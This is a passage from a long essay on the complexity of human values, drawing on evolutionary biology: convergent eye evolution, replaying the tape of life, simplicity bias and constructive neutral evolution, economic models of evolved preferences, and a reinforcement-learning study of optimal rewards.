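Gavriouchkina, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A single-cell atlas of the bobtail squid visual and nervous system*, compared squid and vertebrate eyes by measuring which genes were active in 98,537 squid cells. They found only four types of cell in the squid's retina, two of them receptors. A vertebrate retina also contains nerve cells that process the signal before it leaves the eye. The squid's receptors connect directly to large lobes of the brain, where a layered outer region seems to do much the same processing. The anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal noticed the likeness a century ago and called this region the "deep retina". So the processing may have converged too, although in squid it happens in the brain.

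Different lineages have also made lenses from whatever proteins they had. Nearly any protein will work optically if cells can pack it densely and keep it clear. Squid lenses consist of two families of protein descended from enzymes, and the bobtail squid has 193 copies of the genes for one of these families. Nilsson's classic example of proteins with a second function in the lens is the stress proteins, which cells use to protect other proteins from damage.

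Nilsson gives a reason why shape should converge more closely than chemistry. Many genes affect the size and shape of an eye, so individuals vary almost continuously, and selection can adjust the organ until it performs close to the physical limits. Proteins change in separate jumps, when a mutation alters their sequence. Most of these mutations are harmful or make no difference, which leaves few for selection to act on at any time. The direction of a protein's evolution therefore depends largely on which mutations happen to occur.

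Eyes converged in the sense that several lineages evolved an organ that focuses light on a sheet of receptors, but they did not evolve the same cells, wiring or proteins. A specification detailed enough to build an octopus eye would be very long, and a complete specification of a human eye would not supply most of it. The description of what the eyes share is short partly because it leaves out everything that didn't converge.

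### Shared genes

The optical resemblance is less impressive because the lineages started with some genes in common. In the 1990s, geneticists found that mutations in corresponding genes, called *Pax-6* in vertebrates and *eyeless* in flies, cause similar eye defects in fruit flies, mice and humans. Switching on eye-development genes in other parts of a fly's body can also make extra eyes grow there. Based on such results, Walter Gehring and Kazuho Ikeo proposed that the eyes of nearly all animals with a left and right side have a single origin, with *Pax-6* as the "master control gene".

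Biologists now more often speak of deep homology, which means that distant relatives build similar structures with genes inherited from a common ancestor, even if the structures themselves arose separately. Nilsson objects to the idea of a single origin because an embryo uses *Pax-6* repeatedly as it develops. The gene may originally have marked out a light-sensing cell, or just some part of the nervous system, and evolution could later have reused it wherever an eye was useful. *Posterior eyespots in larval chitons* describes a probable case of this reuse. Chitons are armoured molluscs whose larvae have light-sensing cells at the front, middle and rear of the body. The rear cells have most of the molecular features of eyes in the head, which suggests that the same genetic programme was switched on again in a new place.

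Gavriouchkina and colleagues also found that *Pax-6* is only weakly active in the bobtail squid's receptors, and that the standard eye-building genes are rarely active together. But they sampled adult retinas, so the genes could have worked together earlier, while the eye was forming in the embryo. They suggest that the common ancestor of squid, flies and humans already had two types of receptor and two types of nerve cell behind them. Cup-shaped eyes with a few receptors and some shading pigment may be just as old. Even if so, the lens and the focused image came later and arose separately.

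Picciani and colleagues studied animals outside this group, comparing three jellyfish species whose lineages separated at least 505 million years ago and whose eyes evolved independently. They looked for genes that were more active in the eye-bearing tissue than in the mouth and stomach. Of 2,682 genes that each species has in a single copy, only 19 were more active there in all three. The overlap among families of related genes was no greater than expected by chance, but the shared families included several with known roles in vision, including opsins, the light-sensitive proteins of animal eyes.

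These results probably understate the similarity, because the samples were small, the data for one species had no replicates, and the tissue included other sense organs and nerves around the eyes. Even so, the results are far from what we would expect if one inherited programme built every eye.

Opsins seem to have a single origin. Every animal that sees uses them, although animals also have cryptochromes, an older kind of light-sensing protein. Nilsson suggests that opsins may signal faster, amplify better or suit the green light that penetrates coastal water. If so, their physical advantages could explain why eyes use them. But animals may also have opsins in their eyes because an early ancestor did. The presence of opsins in all eyes doesn't distinguish these explanations, because lineages that inherited the same protein count as only one observation of how it came to be used. The 40 to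 65 origins of eyes are evidence of what evolution tends to do once animals have opsins and certain genes, but much weaker evidence of what it would do without them.

### Replaying the tape

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould turned the general question into a thought experiment in which the tape of life is rewound to the seas of about 500 million years ago and played again. He thought the result would look utterly unlike the living world we know, and he doubted that anything like *Homo sapiens* would appear in a million replays. Gould accepted that selection adapts animals to their surroundings, but he argued that each stage depends on earlier events that could easily have gone otherwise, including catastrophes that some lineages survived by luck rather than by being better built.

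Simon Conway Morris, also a palaeontologist, drew the opposite conclusion from much of the same evidence. He argued that life faces a finite set of problems with a finite set of workable solutions, so "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited". He can therefore accept all the accidents that Gould describes but deny that they make much difference to the kinds of organism that result.

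Biologists have since run, on a small scale, the experiment that Gould regretted nobody could run. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reviews the results. In the longest-running example, Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestor in 1988. Researchers move a small part of each population into fresh medium every day and freeze samples every 500 generations. By 2018 the populations had passed 65,000 generations, and all twelve had evolved larger cells, faster growth and much higher fitness. Mutations had often occurred in the same genes in different populations, but rarely at the same letter of the DNA.

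The medium contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't feed on when oxygen is present. After more than 31,000 generations, one population gained the ability to do so and grew several times more numerous. Despite the large benefit, none of the other eleven had gained it by 65,000 generations. The ability might have come from a single, extremely rare mutation that could have happened in any population at any time, or it might have depended on earlier mutations that only this population had.

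To find out, Blount and others thawed bacteria from 16 points in that population's history and let them evolve again, thousands of times in all. Citrate use evolved again only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later, so something before then had made it possible. Later work showed how much the order of events mattered. In the original ancestor, the ability would have been slightly useful, but mutants with it would have lost out to rivals that were quickly getting better at using glucose. Those improvements made citrate use harmful for a time. By the time further mutations made it slightly useful again, competition had weakened enough for the citrate users to survive and improve.

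This is a very exact case of path dependence, but it happened in only one of twelve populations, and all twelve gained fitness in parallel. Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 similar studies and found that outcomes often repeat, especially in overall fitness, but that populations differ more when researchers look more closely at their traits and genes. Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, likewise finds that evolution can be fairly predictable at higher levels even though individual mutations are not.

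Selection can also erase differences that history has produced. In one experiment, researchers took bacteria from each of Lenski's populations after 2,000 generations on glucose and gave them a different sugar, maltose. Their fitness varied greatly at first, but became much alike within 1,000 generations. But populations that do equally well in the environment they evolved in often differ considerably when moved to another, because mutations that made no difference in the old environment matter in the new one. Likewise, two sets of drives could have been equally good at keeping ancestral humans alive and reproducing, yet lead to quite different behaviour in a modern city.

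For animals in the wild, the evidence consists mainly of examples. Sabre teeth evolved at least five times among mammals, which supports Conway Morris's view. But many lineages solved the same problem in different ways, or evolved a solution found nowhere else. Woodpeckers hammer into dead wood and pull out grubs with a long tongue, while the aye-aye, a lemur, gnaws into the wood and pulls them out with a long, thin finger. New Zealand had no native land mammals except bats, and its birds and insects didn't evolve into close copies of the animals found elsewhere. Elephants, chameleons and the human lineage each evolved only once.

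We can't tell from either list how often convergence occurs, because nobody knows how many lineages faced the conditions that produced sabre teeth and never evolved them. Blount and colleagues call this unknown number the missing denominator. They do find that close relatives generally converge more often than distant ones. Close relatives have similar genes and develop in similar ways, so they tend to respond alike to the same pressure. Evolution may therefore be predictable within one branch of the tree of life even if that branch's starting point was an accident.

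Convergence is much better evidence for something like a law when the lineages started far apart than when they are close relatives, and better still if someone has counted the failures to converge. It also helps to have decided beforehand what would count as the same result, since birds, bats and insects all fly but their wings are built very differently. The focusing of light does well on the first point, because squid and vertebrates separated before either had a camera eye. Human motives do badly on all three. A motive shared with chimpanzees might come straight from a common ancestor, and even if it evolved twice, the two lineages began with nearly the same brain.

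Gould and Conway Morris disagree less about eyes than the usual summaries suggest. Gould could accept that some animals would see in nearly every replay of evolution and still doubt that any of them would be human. Conway Morris went further, and subtitled his 2003 book *Life's Solution* "Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe". The repeated evolution of eyes does little to show that humans were inevitable, because an animal can see well without wanting what humans want, as octopuses presumably do.

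### What values would need to have in common with eyes

For the analogy to hold, drives would need to have evolved in response to an external problem as fixed as the physics of light. Light travels in straight lines and bends on entering a lens for every animal, and this doesn't change as eyes evolve. Nilsson argues, however, that eyes evolve to serve particular tasks. An animal can tell day from night without forming an image, but it needs one to catch prey. The animal's way of life therefore sets the task, and optics then determines the solution.

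Social life might pose a similar problem for drives, since any animal that repeatedly meets the same companions has to deal with cheats. But the companions' drives also evolve in response. A tendency to trust others may help an animal in a population of reciprocators but seriously harm it among cheats. Blount and colleagues point out that organisms can alter their environment and so change which adaptations are open to them later. If that happens often with social motives, there may be several stable arrangements, and which one a lineage reaches would depend on where it began.

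People would also have to agree on how much detail a description of values needs. "Cares for its young" is short and would probably apply to many lineages on many replays, but it doesn't specify whether a parent should let a grown child make a bad marriage. With eyes, we can test which details matter. If changing the lens protein leaves the image as sharp as before, the protein doesn't matter for seeing. We have no such test for values apart from human judgement. Suppose another species cared for its young until they could feed themselves and then felt nothing for them. A biologist might record the same adaptation in that species and in ours, but most human parents would think something important was missing.

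## Does evolution favour simple forms or pile up needless complexity?

Eyes resemble one another because light behaves the same way everywhere, and *Optima and Simplicity in Nature* (2022) offers a general version of that explanation. Many of the limits that physics places on organisms can be stated briefly, and the forms that do best within them tend to have short descriptions too. This explanation applies only where organisms face a fixed external problem, and social motives may not have evolved to solve one. Some biologists think evolution has a tendency even without such a problem, but they disagree about whether it is towards simple or complex forms. One group has found that random mutations produce simple forms far more often than complex ones. Another argues that living things accumulate complexity that does not benefit them.

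### Why mutations produce simple forms

An organism's genotype is its genes, and its phenotype is the body or behaviour that results. Many genotypes usually lead to the same phenotype. Suppose a genome has 100 positions, each holding a 0 or a 1. If a certain shape requires particular values at 20 positions, the other 80 can hold anything, so $2^{80}$ genomes build that shape. Only $2^{40}$ genomes build a shape that requires particular values at 60 positions. A random genome is therefore about a trillion times as likely to build the first shape as the second.

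Repetitive shapes tend to need fewer instructions, because the same ones can be reused for every repeat. *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022) compares mutation to monkeys at typewriters. A monkey needs a thousand correct keystrokes to type "0101…" out to a thousand digits. If its keyboard is connected to a computer, it can get the same result with the 21 keystrokes of an instruction to print "01" 500 times.

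Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, turned this intuition into a bound. They start from the same inequality that limits how many bits accidents can add to a description. For a process $f$ that turns random inputs of size $n$ into outputs, and produces the output $x$ with probability $P(x)$, it rearranges to

$$P(x) \le 2^{-K(x \mid f,n) + c}.$$

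An output that turns up often must therefore have a short description given the process. If the process is itself simple, having it for free saves very little, and $K(x \mid f,n)$ is close to $K(x)$. In practice, Dingle and colleagues replace $K$ with an estimate $\tilde K$, which they usually get from a compression method. Their working version is

$$P(x) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde K(x) - b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the process but not on $x$. For the folding of RNA molecules 55 letters long, $a$ is about 0.32, so ten more bits of estimated complexity lower the limit roughly ninefold.

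For processes of this kind, the counting argument's assumption that all forms are equally likely is wrong by many orders of magnitude. But the bound is only an upper limit on each form's probability, so a simple form can also be rare. And because the bound applies to individual forms, it doesn't show that simple forms as a group are more common than complex ones. If one simple form turned up in 1% of trials and a million complex forms shared the rest equally, the simple form would be about 10,000 times as common as any one complex form, yet 99% of trials would produce something complex.

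### Tiles, proteins, RNA and yeast

Selection could undo a bias in mutation. To test this, Johnston and colleagues simulated the evolution of polyominoes, which are shapes made of square tiles joined at the edges, like Tetris pieces. Each genome specified a set of tiles and which edges stick together, and the shape assembled itself from these rules. Fitness depended only on size and was highest at 16 tiles, so all 13,079,255 possible shapes of that size were equally fit. Only 17 of them, just over a millionth of the total, look the same after a quarter turn, but these made up about 30% of the shapes that took over a population.

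The shapes that won most often were also the most common among randomly chosen genomes. Selection can only act on variants that have appeared, and a form that appears often may take over before a rarer one appears at all. Johnston and colleagues argue that a strong enough bias towards frequently appearing forms can outweigh differences in fitness.

Proteins show a similar pattern. Many work in clusters that assemble themselves, and Johnston and colleagues analysed about 34,000 such clusters from a public archive of protein structures. They measured a cluster's complexity by how many different kinds of contact surface it needs. The most common clusters needed few, and among clusters of six units, symmetrical arrangements were far more common than their share of all possible arrangements would predict. Johnston and colleagues attribute this mainly to biased mutation rather than an undiscovered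 advantage of symmetry. The tile model supports their explanation, though they think the close numerical match between tiles and proteins is partly luck.

RNA molecules fold when their letters pair up with each other. A chain of 30 letters can fold in about three million patterns, but a database of natural RNAs contained only 17,603 of them, and patterns that compress well were much more likely to appear. Each pattern's frequency in the database correlated with its frequency among random sequences at 0.71. For chains of 100 letters, with the folds grouped into a few broad shapes, the correlation was 0.92.

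The example closest to behaviour is a model of how yeast cells divide, because its output is a pattern over time. The model has 60 equations and 156 adjustable numbers. Johnston and colleagues chose the numbers at random five million times and recorded how the concentration of a key protein complex rose and fell. Simple curves were far more common than complicated ones, and real yeast has the simplest and most common curve. Many of the other curves might not run a working cell cycle, though, so selection may also have played a part.

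### When the bias is weak or absent

The bound in terms of $\tilde K$ depends on several conditions. The process must be nonlinear and have many possible outputs, with far more inputs than outputs. It also shouldn't produce many outputs like the digits of π, which have a short description that a compression method would miss. The most important condition for values is that the process itself has a short description.

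Dingle and colleagues built a process that breaks this condition. It uses a 32 by 32 grid, with each entry randomly set to 1 or −1, to turn one 32-bit string into another. Some outputs were much more common than others, but their frequency was unrelated to their complexity. The grid takes 1,024 bits to specify and each output has only 32, so the random entries in the grid determine which outputs are common. They then built grids by writing out one row and shifting it along by one place for each new row. Simple outputs were again more common, but only when the first row was itself very simple.

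RNA folding passes this test because the same pairing rules apply to a chain of any length. The process that builds a brain from genes is harder to classify, since evolution also shaped the rules of development, partly by accident. *Mapping life's disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space*, a January 2026 study of the forms of organisms, describes the relation between genes and form as highly dependent on context, with interactions among genes, feedback during growth and the environment all affecting the result. According to *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems*, researchers have yet to determine which systems show the bias.

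There is some evidence of a bias towards simple forms beyond molecules. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports it in Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, branching figures that a computer program draws from a few numerical "genes" as a simplified model of how bodies develop. The paper adds that clear evidence from real development will be harder to get, because the problems are more difficult and the data much scarcer. Johnston and colleagues expect the bias to be weak for traits that many genes affect, because small changes in these traits may go about equally in all directions. Most behavioural traits are like this.

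### Parts that come to need each other

The case that evolution piles up needless complexity starts with the roundabout way some living machinery works. In *Trypanosoma brucei*, the parasite that causes sleeping sickness, some genetic messages don't encode working proteins when the cell first copies them. More than 1,000 small guide RNAs and 70 proteins then insert and delete over 3,000 letters, which only restores the messages that the parasite's ancestors had without editing.

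In 1999, the molecular evolutionist Arlin Stoltzfus proposed a way for such arrangements to arise, which he called constructive neutral evolution. *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later* (Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues, 2021) describes the steps. Suppose one protein happens to stick to a second. The contact has no benefit at first, but it would hold the second protein in shape if a mutation damaged it. When such a mutation occurs, the organism functions as well as before, so selection doesn't remove the mutation, and it can spread through the population by chance. The organism now needs both proteins to do what the second used to do alone, and selection preserves the contact because losing it would expose the damage.

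Michael Gray and colleagues later compared this process to a ratchet. Removing the new dependence would take one particular reverse mutation, whereas many different mutations could add further dependences. The added complexity need not benefit the organism at any step.

Joseph Thornton's laboratory examined a case of this kind in 2012. Cells move protons across membranes with a molecular pump called the V-ATPase, which contains a rotating ring of proteins. *Recurrent sequence evolution after independent gene duplication* describes the ancestral ring as having seven copies of one protein and one copy of another. In the ancestors of fungi, an accident duplicated the gene for the seven-copy protein. At first the two versions were interchangeable. Each then lost a different surface for binding its neighbours, and a single mutation in each gene is enough to reproduce these losses. The ring now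 has six copies of one version, one of the other, and one of the protein whose gene was not duplicated.

The laboratory reconstructed the ancestral protein and found that it could replace either descendant in living yeast. The ring went from two kinds of protein to three, and the cell now needs all three, though Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues note that the pump gained no new function.

At least eight other duplications of the same gene seem to have followed a similar course. If so, this piece of needless complexity is fairly predictable and adds few bits, because someone who knows that a lineage duplicated the gene can guess much of what happened next.

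Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues acknowledge weak points in the theory. Most of the proposed cases are still speculative, and it isn't clear whether keeping the spare capacities reduces fitness. The theory is also stated only in words, so it can't yet predict how fast complexity should build up or where it should stop.

### McShea and Brandon's law

The biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon argue in *Biology's First Law* (2010) that diversity and complexity tend to increase in any evolving system with variation and heredity, unless selection or some constraint opposes the increase (quoted in Edelman 2026, *On the evolutionary dynamics of complexity and consciousness*). By complexity they mean the number of different kinds of part. Suppose an animal has 50 identical segments. Without selection, each segment would accumulate its own heritable changes, and the animal's descendants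 would eventually have 50 different kinds of segment.

McShea and Brandon's law describes a tendency towards greater complexity that is always present. This is a stronger claim than the familiar point that the earliest organisms were about as simple as living things can be. If lineages change at random from that starting point, the most complex organisms alive will become more complex over time, even if any one lineage is as likely to get simpler. Miconi (2008), in *Evolution and Complexity*, follows McShea's earlier work in calling this a passive trend. The law is hard to refute with any particular lineage, because McShea and Brandon can attribute a loss of complexity to selection or a constraint.

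Catherall-Ostler and Dixit (2025), in *The Constructive Neutral Evolution of Behaviour*, stress that constructive neutral evolution raises complexity only where something masks the damage a change would do, and where changes that add dependencies are more likely than changes that remove them. If removals were more likely, neutral evolution would gradually make a system simpler.

### How far the two sides disagree

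Some of the disagreement arises because researchers measure different things. The simplicity results concern approximate Kolmogorov complexity, while McShea and Brandon count kinds of parts, and defenders of constructive neutral evolution count parts or the interactions a system needs to work. Edelman explains that biologists count parts because nobody knows how to apply Kolmogorov complexity to an organism, and quotes McShea asking how anyone would find the shortest algorithm that generates a sponge.

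These measures can give opposite answers. A set of a hundred rods whose lengths are the first hundred square numbers has a hundred kinds of part but can be described in one line. DNA has only four kinds of letter, but a long strand may take millions of bits to describe.

For protein clusters the measures nearly agree, because Johnston and colleagues estimated complexity from the kinds of contact surface. The fungal ring became more complex by their standard too. This doesn't contradict their results, which concern the forms that turn up when genomes vary widely, whereas a ratchet acts on a form that already works. In *Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf* (2022), Johnston and colleagues predict that earlier forms should be simpler than later ones, since lineages need time to find the rarer, more complex variants.

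*Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* (October 2025) helps explain how evolution can favour short descriptions while complexity still grows. It bounds the probability of a change from one form to another using conditional complexity, which is the length of the shortest description of the new form given the old one. A small change to a very complicated organ has low conditional complexity, so a lineage can take a long series of likely steps and end up with a form that has a very long description. The bound also allows a jump to a simple form, such as rebuilding an animal's motives around fitness alone, because a short description stays short wherever the lineage starts. But the bound is only an upper limit, so it doesn't show that any available mutation would make that jump.

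The two sides differ about what a typical mutation does to form. Johnston and colleagues cite studies of teeth and leaves in which mutations led to simpler forms more often than to more complex ones. In McShea and Brandon's account, mutations make parts less alike. Who is right depends on how genes encode the parts. An animal's segments will become less alike if each has its own genes, but if one set of instructions builds them all, a mutation changes them together and they stay alike. McShea and Brandon could call shared instructions a constraint, but then we can conclude little about animals from their law until we know how common such instructions are.

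A mutation can also simplify a form while complicating the machinery that produces it. Trypanosomes use guide RNAs to edit some of their messenger RNAs, but the edited messages encode ordinary proteins, and a description of those proteins would not include the guide RNAs.

### Selection can go either way

Selection sometimes favours added complexity. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in our blood, has four units. Reconstructions of its ancestors suggest that pairing single units may have been neutral, but that joining two pairs into a group of four immediately brought useful properties, such as cooperation between the units in binding oxygen.

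Selection can also keep molecular machines simple. Bacteria often have simpler versions of machines found in animals and plants. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues connect this with population size. In a very large population, selection can remove additions that are only slightly harmful, while in a small one they may spread by chance. Many animals have populations small enough for this to happen, so needless complexity is more likely to persist in them.

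In *Evolution Selects For and Against Complexity*, Yaeger (2007) simulated creatures with neural networks for brains in a virtual world where they could eat, fight and mate. He recorded every birth and death in an ordinary run, then repeated the run with births and deaths at the same moments but with parents and victims chosen at random. He measured complexity as, roughly, how far a network combines specialised parts with overall coordination. He concluded that selection favoured more complex networks when they improved survival and reproduction, and opposed further increases once existing abilities were "good enough". He points out that the simulation had effectively one niche and hardly more than one species. The study also measured the complexity of the creatures' networks, which is different from the complexity of what they seek.

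### What carries over to motives

The systems that showed simplicity bias in these studies don't include any drives. In their reply, Johnston and colleagues treat the evolution of brains as an open question, and explain that they chose fairly simple systems because testing for the bias requires knowing what could have evolved but didn't. Testing for it in motives would require a list of possible sets of drives, an estimate of how often random genetic change produces each set, and a measure of each set's description length. Many genes affect behaviour, so the test might well find the weak bias that Johnston and colleagues expect for traits influenced by many genes.

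Catherall-Ostler and Dixit apply constructive neutral evolution to whole animals, which brings it closer to motives. Their main example is the ritual that stingless bees perform before the queen lays an egg. Depending on the species, workers may bow, tremble, dart at the queen and retreat, or freeze as if hypnotised. Not all of these steps seem necessary, since a queen living among workers of another species often still lays.

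They suggest that workers originally just tapped the queen with their antennae, which gave her a strong urge to lay eggs. A mutation then made workers dart at her. Darting would normally risk a fight, but a queen with this urge ignored it, so the mutation did no harm and could spread by chance. Other odd movements could have followed in the same way. In this account, the queen's motive masks the harm that such mutations would otherwise do, and the behaviour around it becomes more elaborate.

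Catherall-Ostler and Dixit's evidence is suggestive at best. They cite 13 comparisons of animal signals, such as birdsong and lizards' head-bobbing, in which researchers tested a model without selection against several models with it. The model without selection ranked first in seven and never below third. This fits chance divergence, but chance can make species differ without a ratchet, and the two say that their hypothesis remains to be tested. One reason they give for doubt is that whole behaviours use more energy than stray contacts between molecules, so fewer of them may be truly neutral.

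Even if the ratchet works, it might not make values more complex. If evolution had inserted several needless hormones between an empty stomach and the feeling of hunger, the body would take longer to describe, but what a hungry person wants would not. Neutral changes have to affect what people care about to make values more complex. They can do so because a difference can matter to people without affecting fitness. For example, a mutation that made some melodies slightly more moving than others might have no effect on how many children people had.

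If each lasting change of this kind added ten bits, 800 changes would add up to the 1,000 bytes in Arbital's example. Neither the simplicity results nor the work on neutral evolution gives an estimate of how many such changes there have been.

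## Why did selection for one thing produce many drives?

Chance changes might add detail to what people care about, but the godshatter argument doesn't rely on them. In Yudkowsky's essay, each drive spread because it helped those who had it reproduce. Economists and computer scientists have built models in which selection acts directly on what a creature wants, so one can work out when selection favors wanting something other than fitness, and ask how long a description of those wants would be.

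### Preferences that correct mistakes

The economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, consider an agent with a single choice, such as whether to eat some food. The agent survives long enough to reproduce with probability $p$ if it eats and $q$ if it doesn't. It can't observe these probabilities, but it gets a signal about each, which may be unreliable, and uses the same fixed rule to turn each signal into an estimate, $\hat p$ or $\hat q$.

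Success gives the agent a utility of 1, failure gives 0, and the act of eating gives an extra amount $y$, whatever happens afterwards. The agent therefore eats whenever

$$y + \hat p > \hat q.$$

If $y$ is zero, the agent cares only about success. Samuelson and Swinkels show that the value of $y$ that makes success most likely satisfies

$$E[\,p - q \mid \hat p - \hat q = -y\,] = 0.$$

When the agent is exactly undecided about whether to eat, eating and not eating should on average be equally good for it. An agent that judges such cases correctly without any pleasure in eating has no use for the pleasure. If it tends to misjudge them, a liking or a distaste for eating raises its chances.

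In one of their examples, $p$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent sees it exactly. The true value of $q$ is always one third, but the agent's signal about it is random noise, also spread evenly from 0 to 1. An agent with no taste for food succeeds half the time. It passes up too many meals because the noise often makes going without look safer than it is. The best value of $y$ is one third, which raises the success rate to about 52.5%. An agent that knew $q$ would succeed about 55.6% of the time and would need no taste for food.

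On this account, a pleasure makes up for what the agent doesn't know, so its strength needn't match how much the activity matters. Samuelson and Swinkels say that courtship needs no pleasure of its own if the agent likes sex and knows how to get it. Conversely, hardly anyone can go more than a few seconds without blinking, presumably because our ancestors were unlikely to have reliable information that not blinking was a good idea.

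Samuelson and Swinkels think it is much harder for selection to give an agent better knowledge than to give it useful drives. If people differ slightly in how much they like carrots, selection can favour the strength of liking that works best, however complicated the chemistry behind it. Building in an understanding of vitamin A would take trial and error over a vastly larger set of possibilities. They estimate that a summary of what we know about nutrition would run to thousands of pages and would probably still guide us less well than our tastes do.

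Yudkowsky attributes the survival of separate drives to selection not having had time to replace them. Samuelson and Swinkels assume that selection has already found the best possible preferences, and separate drives remain anyway. If they are right, another billion years of selection would not turn people into single-minded fitness maximisers unless people also came to judge the consequences of their actions almost perfectly. In their examples, better information usually shrinks the extra utility attached to things other than fitness, although they also construct a case in which the agent needs a correction only where its information is better.

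### Tastes that depend on the situation

The same reasoning explains some odder human wants. People find cashews hard to resist in a bowl on the table but easy to leave in the pantry, and many would rather not see them than see them and hold back. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that our ancestors could judge some things better than others. Hunters could observe hunting conditions, which changed quickly. The risk of famine changed slowly, and people could predict little about the next year from several good ones. A hunter who thought a trip too dangerous was therefore often right, while someone who thought food too plentiful to bother eating was often wrong.

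A single strong liking for meat would send people on reckless hunts, and a weak one would let them walk away from food in front of them. A moderate liking combined with discomfort at leaving visible food uneaten avoids both mistakes. In one numerical version, the best preferences give eating a utility of 1/8 in every situation and subtract 1/4 for refusing visible food.

Conditions like this one make a description of human values longer, because it has to include which cue matters and by how much. Samuelson and Swinkels find that the best preferences can depend on fine details of the setting. But they also say that people get utility from few things compared with the variety of situations they face. Evolution can distinguish only so many actions, and the ways to get food may change too fast for preferences to keep up.

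Even a long list of tastes may follow from a short rule. Suppose the agent meets a thousand kinds of food, and the chance of success without eating, $q$, differs for each. If everything else is as in the example above, the best liking for each food is

$$y = 1 - 2q.$$

Recording a thousand likings at eight bits each takes 1,000 bytes, the same size as Arbital's hypothetical specification of worthwhile happiness. Anyone who already knows the thousand values of $q$ can work out the likings from the formula alone, so the length of the record comes from the environment, as it did with the poisonous plants on the island.

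Fears work in a similar way. Samuelson and Swinkels imagine a snake-infested swamp where one visit in a thousand ends in a fatal bite and the rest pass without any sign of snakes. They compare it with a poisonous mushroom that kills two eaters in a thousand and makes the others ill. The mushroom is more dangerous per encounter, but someone who eats it will probably survive and learn to avoid it, while the swamp gives no warning. Selection should therefore produce a stubborn fear of snakes but let people learn about mushrooms largely from experience. One rule covers both cases, which is that people should instinctively fear the dangers they are unlikely to discover in time. A person can have these fears without knowing the rule, and their brain may store each fear separately.

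### Happiness as a measuring instrument

Samuelson and Swinkels ask which things should feel good, while Rayo and Becker (2005), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, a draft of an article published in 2007, ask how good a given amount of success should feel. Their agent chooses an action, such as climbing a particular tree, and feels happy or unhappy depending on how much fruit it collects. Its happiness has a maximum and a minimum, and it can't tell two actions apart if the happiness it expects from them is nearly the same.

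Without a maximum and minimum level of happiness, selection could make happiness rise so steeply with success that even small differences between actions became obvious. With these limits, happiness can rise steeply only over a narrow range, which has to be where it helps most. Rayo and Becker prove that the best arrangement is a single step, where the agent feels as bad as possible below a certain amount of fruit and as good as possible above it. As the agent's perception gets sharper, the step moves towards the amount it can expect when it does its best. They compare this to the pupil, which adjusts to the light so that the eye can see differences.

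The expected amount changes over time, so the step has to move. If good fortune tends to last and everyone shares the same weather, the best benchmark for a season is

$$\hat y_t = y_{t-1} + \bar y_t - \bar y_{t-1},$$

where $y_{t-1}$ is what the agent collected last season and $\bar y$ is the average for the group. Suppose someone collected 12 baskets last season while the average was 10, and the average has now risen to 13. The benchmark is 15. If they collect 13 baskets they will be unhappy, although they have more than last year and as much as their neighbours. If both figures stay at 13 next season, the benchmark falls to 13 and the same harvest makes them happy.

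One line of algebra therefore yields several seemingly separate facts about human nature. People get used to what they have, compare themselves with their neighbours, and eventually get used to their neighbours' success as well. Luck affects their mood only briefly. Rayo and Becker note that an agent that always does its best is happy or unhappy purely by chance, because the benchmark already accounts for everything predictable.

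In Rayo and Becker's model, fruit stands for all the goals that helped our ancestors reproduce, which they suggest included wealth, health, sex and the well-being of friends and kin. They assume this list rather than derive it. Their rule is short, but it only describes how happiness responds to success, and the complexity of human values is mostly about what counts as success.

Psychologists report that when people choose things, they routinely overestimate how much they will enjoy them. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, argue that this gap between choice and enjoyment may be evolution's solution to a design problem. If so, anyone specifying human drives would have to say whether they are describing what moves people to act, what people feel afterwards, or both.

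### Searching for the best reward

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and learns to choose actions that lead to more reward. Programmers usually reward the program for exactly what they want it to achieve. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues asked what happens when the reward can differ from that goal. They specified a simulated agent, a set of environments and a measure of fitness, then searched possible rewards for the one whose agents, after learning from it for a lifetime, had achieved the most fitness on average.

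Singh and colleagues were interested in curiosity and play, which psychologists had once tried to explain through more basic needs. Clark Hull, for example, held that all motivation comes from a few bodily needs, such as hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain, or from things an animal has learned to associate with them. But hungry rats will sometimes explore a new place before they eat, and will cross an electrified grid to get to one. Monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Children explore soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring leads to food. Learned rewards also lose their appeal unless the original reward keeps following them, while exploring keeps its appeal. Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution built these motives in.

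Singh and colleagues' first simulated world is a grid of 36 squares, split by barriers into four rooms. Two boxes stand in two of the four corners, and their positions vary between lifetimes. A closed box always contains food. When the agent opens one, it has one step to eat before the food escapes. An open box has a 10% chance of closing at each step. Fitness is the number of times the agent eats. The reward could depend only on whether the agent was hungry and whether each box was open, closed or half-open (the moment when the food is available). That leaves seven possible situations, each with its own reward. They tried 54,000 combinations of reward values.

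The table shows the winner for lifetimes of 10,000 steps with food always available, and the best reward that depended only on eating.

| Situation | Best reward | Best reward for eating alone |
|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Just ate, only one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, one open and one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, one open and one half-open | 0.2 | −0.005 |
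| Hungry, one closed and one half-open | 0.1 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 |

The winning reward function rewards the agent for opening a box even if it then fails to eat. Agents with this reward function learned to run back and forth between the boxes, which is usually the best way to get food. Agents that were rewarded only for eating mostly stayed near one box and waited for it to close.

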